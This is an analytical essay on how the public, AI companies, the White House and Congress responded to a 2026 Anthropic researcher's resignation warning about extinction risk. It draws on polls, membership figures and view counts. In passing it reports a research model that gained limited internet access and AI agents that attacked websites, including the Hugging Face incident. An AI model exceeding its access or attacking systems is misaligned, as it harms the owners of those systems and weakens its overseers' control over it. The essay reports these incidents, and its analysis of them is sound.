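Most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, though support for a complete stop again depended on the question. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is already good enough and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted them to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most people wanted to slow AI down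 but not stop it. The public was close to Amodei's position on this question, although 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Still not a priority

Before the warnings, even people who expected extinction rarely treated it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues, but 25% thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two. That leaves only about 2% (27 − 25) who did both. The share who prioritised AI was therefore about

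2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

among voters who thought extinction likely, and

(6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27) ≈ 5%

among everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how important voters considered it. The ones who did give AI priority were mostly worried about something else, perhaps jobs or data centres.

In October, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, but they could pick several issues, so the figure cannot be compared with Jain's 6%. Gallup chose the 16 domestic worries it asked about in March 2026, so AI's absence from the list is better evidence of what its researchers expected than of what worried the public, though SmarterArticles takes it as a sign of indifference. The March poll was also too early to show the effect of the September warnings.

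The midterm elections on 3 November are not much help either, since half of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### What people did

After the warnings, new members rushed to join PauseAI, and its November march was larger than the one it held in London in February. SmarterArticles therefore goes too far when it sums up the public's response as "Nothing happened". Its main evidence is the February march, which took place more than six months before Coxon resigned.

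Even that rush was small compared with the audience. If 30,000 people joined PauseAI and Coxon's post had 150 million views, one person joined for every 5,000 views. Many were probably repeat views, but even if the post reached only a tenth as many people as it had views, one in 500 joined. Others may have phoned Congress instead, but congressional offices do not routinely publish how many calls they receive, so this comparison leaves them out.

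The numbers may be low partly because Coxon gave the public little to do. He was mainly addressing other employees of AI companies and urging them to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that yet another doomsday post had left people anxious and unsure what to do next. Amodei's three steps didn't give the public much to do either, since only companies and governments can carry them out. The research on fear appeals suggests that a message like this will frighten people more than it motivates them to act.

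Everyday experience of AI may also have made the danger hard to act on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days after the resignation, observed that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of the people building it fear that it could destroy humanity. People who see a chatbot make simple mistakes, such as getting a train time wrong, will not easily believe that it is about to take over the world.

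Some readers took the warnings personally. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, interviewed Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs. Kinder read the warnings on her phone just after dropping her children at school, and said she reacted "as a mother", not as a policy expert. Trippenbach and colleagues had treated harm to children and human extinction as competing subjects for a campaign. For Kinder they were the same subject, but a single interview cannot show how common her reaction was.

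### What companies and governments did

Elites changed their behaviour much more visibly, but most of the steps they took had other possible causes, and several were under way before Coxon's post.

| Step | Date | Cause other than the September warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Unveiled 23 September | They had announced it on 3 September |
| Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | 12 September | Amodei had signed the July statement, and cited the Hugging Face incident |
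| OpenAI's pause in training | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| White House accord | 29 September | Officials already feared AI cyberattacks |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked 16 October | Amodei was already proposing regulation in July |

The pause at OpenAI is the easiest to explain. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. On 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, it had also announced a two-week pause of some training. OpenAI was already willing to stop when its own systems misbehaved, so the warnings are not needed to explain why it did so again.

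The resignation's effect on Amodei's essay is harder to judge. The essay came only four days later, and Hubinger had just said publicly that Anthropic had no plan, so Amodei had an obvious reason to announce something. But both reasons he gave for changing his mind were events of the summer. Altman also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". The chief executives probably held these views already, and the uproar affected when they expressed them and perhaps how much they promised.

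The warnings may have had their greatest effect on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title does not mean that Trump had accepted the argument about superintelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what they must meet.

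Trump joined the accord 15 days after he called the fear of AI a conspiracy. The midterms were five weeks away, and nine in ten Americans had told Quinnipiac that they wanted guardrails. His reversal looks like a response to public alarm, but some kind of agreement was likely anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in mid-July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable. Fears of cyberattacks had also led the administration to improvise rules twice that summer, once over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and once over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A dated early draft would show whether officials had started work on this accord before 8 September.

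Anthropic's draft bill was milder than what its chief executive, Amodei, had proposed publicly. In July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, he had suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could test advanced models and stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had been circulating its bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

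*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised this problem a month earlier. Karpf argued that Anthropic should have no say over how fast the industry was allowed to move, even if Amodei's concern was genuine, because the company was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. The leaked bill gave this argument some support, since a company that sincerely fears extinction may still prefer rules it finds acceptable when it helps to write them.

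Members of Congress from both parties responded to the warnings. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had tried to limit state AI laws the year before, called the risk "scary as hell". Common Dreams quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. These remarks are good evidence that the warnings changed what senators were willing to say in public. But the senators risked little by making them, and Cruz's remark did not commit him to supporting any law.

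### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that several better-known people had said much the same thing since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% after leaving Google that year. View counts show how differently the public received three resignation posts.

| Who resigned | Date | Views of the post |
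|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | 115 million by the next day, 150 million by 10 September |

Sharma is the most useful comparison, because he left the same company only seven months earlier and also gave a dire warning, that "the world is in peril". The difference between the two cases should come from something that changed between February and September, or from something Coxon had that Sharma lacked.

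Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Giving up the shares made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. But he disclosed this in an interview the day after his post, which by then had over 115 million views, so it cannot explain the post's initial spread. Leike and Hinton had also given up senior jobs.

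A near date may have helped. Coxon wrote about everyone dying by the end of the decade. Leike had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like an ordinary dispute at work. But the date can't be the whole explanation, because *AI 2027* had given an even nearer one, though it didn't come from someone who had just resigned from a leading AI company.

The agreement of colleagues looks more important. Warnings of disaster from former employees were no longer surprising by 2026, and the author Cal Newport, who is critical of the episode, wrote that the responses from people still at Anthropic shocked him more than the resignation did. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Unlike the students who sat with the actors in the smoke experiment, readers saw the people closest to the danger confirm it within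 hours, before the company could issue a reassuring statement.

However, public agreement among insiders had not been enough to draw this much attention in July, when more than 1,000 of them signed the statement on pacing. They had asked for tools that might be needed one day, which was sensible but not very newsworthy. Coxon and Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone. MIRI had long argued that advocates should speak this bluntly. The contrast with July supports its view that blunt statements attract more attention, but does not show that they lead to better laws.

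The Hugging Face incident and the other attacks by AI agents since February also made the claim easier to believe, because they gave people recent examples to think of. This is the only explanation that has evidence from before the resignation, which comes from the Engagious focus groups that August.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. Three pollsters found that opinion turned against them in February and March, just as Sharma resigned. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. A public that already disliked AI companies may have been readier to believe the worst about them, as the affect heuristic predicts. Jain's poll is evidence against this, because only 6% of voters put AI among their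 top two issues at the start of June, after opinion on data centres had turned.

No single cause needs to be large, because sharing multiplies small differences. Suppose that each person who sees a post leads, on average, *r* more people to see it, where *r* is less than 1. An initial audience of *S* then grows to

*S* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *S* ÷ (1 − *r*).

With a first audience of a million, a post with *r* = 0.90 reaches 10 million people and a post with *r* = 0.99 reaches 100 million, although the second is only 10% better at getting people to pass it on. A hundredfold gap in views between Coxon and Sharma therefore does not mean that people found Coxon a hundred times as convincing. Somewhat blunter wording, well-placed support, better timing and luck could together have produced that gap.

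Lichtenberg adds a related idea, the availability cascade, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and then repeat it themselves, whatever the evidence. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't indicate whether Coxon was right.

### Marketing, orchestration or panic

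Many critics saw the episode as an advertisement. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026) called it a "festival of aggressive advertising" by companies that want their products to seem powerful. Others suspected that large companies wanted regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. Coxon replied that he had nothing more to gain from Anthropic's valuation. This was true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused of recklessness.

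The episode makes little sense as marketing. According to Axios, AI companies were already panicking about how much the public disliked them. A company preparing to sell shares would not normally have its head of alignment announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products. Axios had also spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened in private, when they had no audience to impress. The theory about smaller rivals only partly fits Anthropic's leaked bill. Overriding state laws would have suited the large companies, but a stricter bill would have done more to shut out competitors.

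On 24 September, the news site Pirate Wires made the more specific accusation that a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One unnamed source also said that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with the resignation. The claims appear in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to an internet forum. They rest on anonymous sources, and nobody appears to have confirmed them.

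If publicists were involved, advocates had learned from earlier warnings that faded after a few days, and made sure this one reached television. Coxon was on CNN by 10 September and on the BBC that weekend. Publicists could hardly have arranged for Hubinger and Marks to agree with him, or for 115 million views in a day. Their involvement would not make the danger any less real, but it would damage Coxon's credibility, because he had denied it and much of the warning's force came from the impression that one worried man had simply had enough.

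Other critics saw the warnings as hysteria. The Daily Wire (2026) conceded that the Hugging Face incident was impressive and concerning, but argued that breaking into a well-known website is very different from hacking critical infrastructure. That is a fair objection to treating the incident as proof that AI could kill everyone, but Amodei's argument was about the agents he expected within a year, with the same faults and greater abilities. Axios itself called the warnings impossible to verify from outside. Independent evaluators with real access could start to make verification possible, so even people who think the fear is overblown have good reason to want them.

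### By early December

Companies and officials were still working on the subject three months later. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a follow-up in which Amodei set out principles for a federal law, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. The speed limit is much more specific than anything in the September essay, which left companies to agree on limits to progress among themselves. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. The first deadline under the White House accord was then less than four weeks away.

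There is less evidence about the public. Protesters were still marching in London, but no pollster seems to have repeated the September questions about extinction, so it is unclear whether the fear had faded or had only dropped out of the news. Politico and Quinnipiac could find out by repeating the questions word for word.
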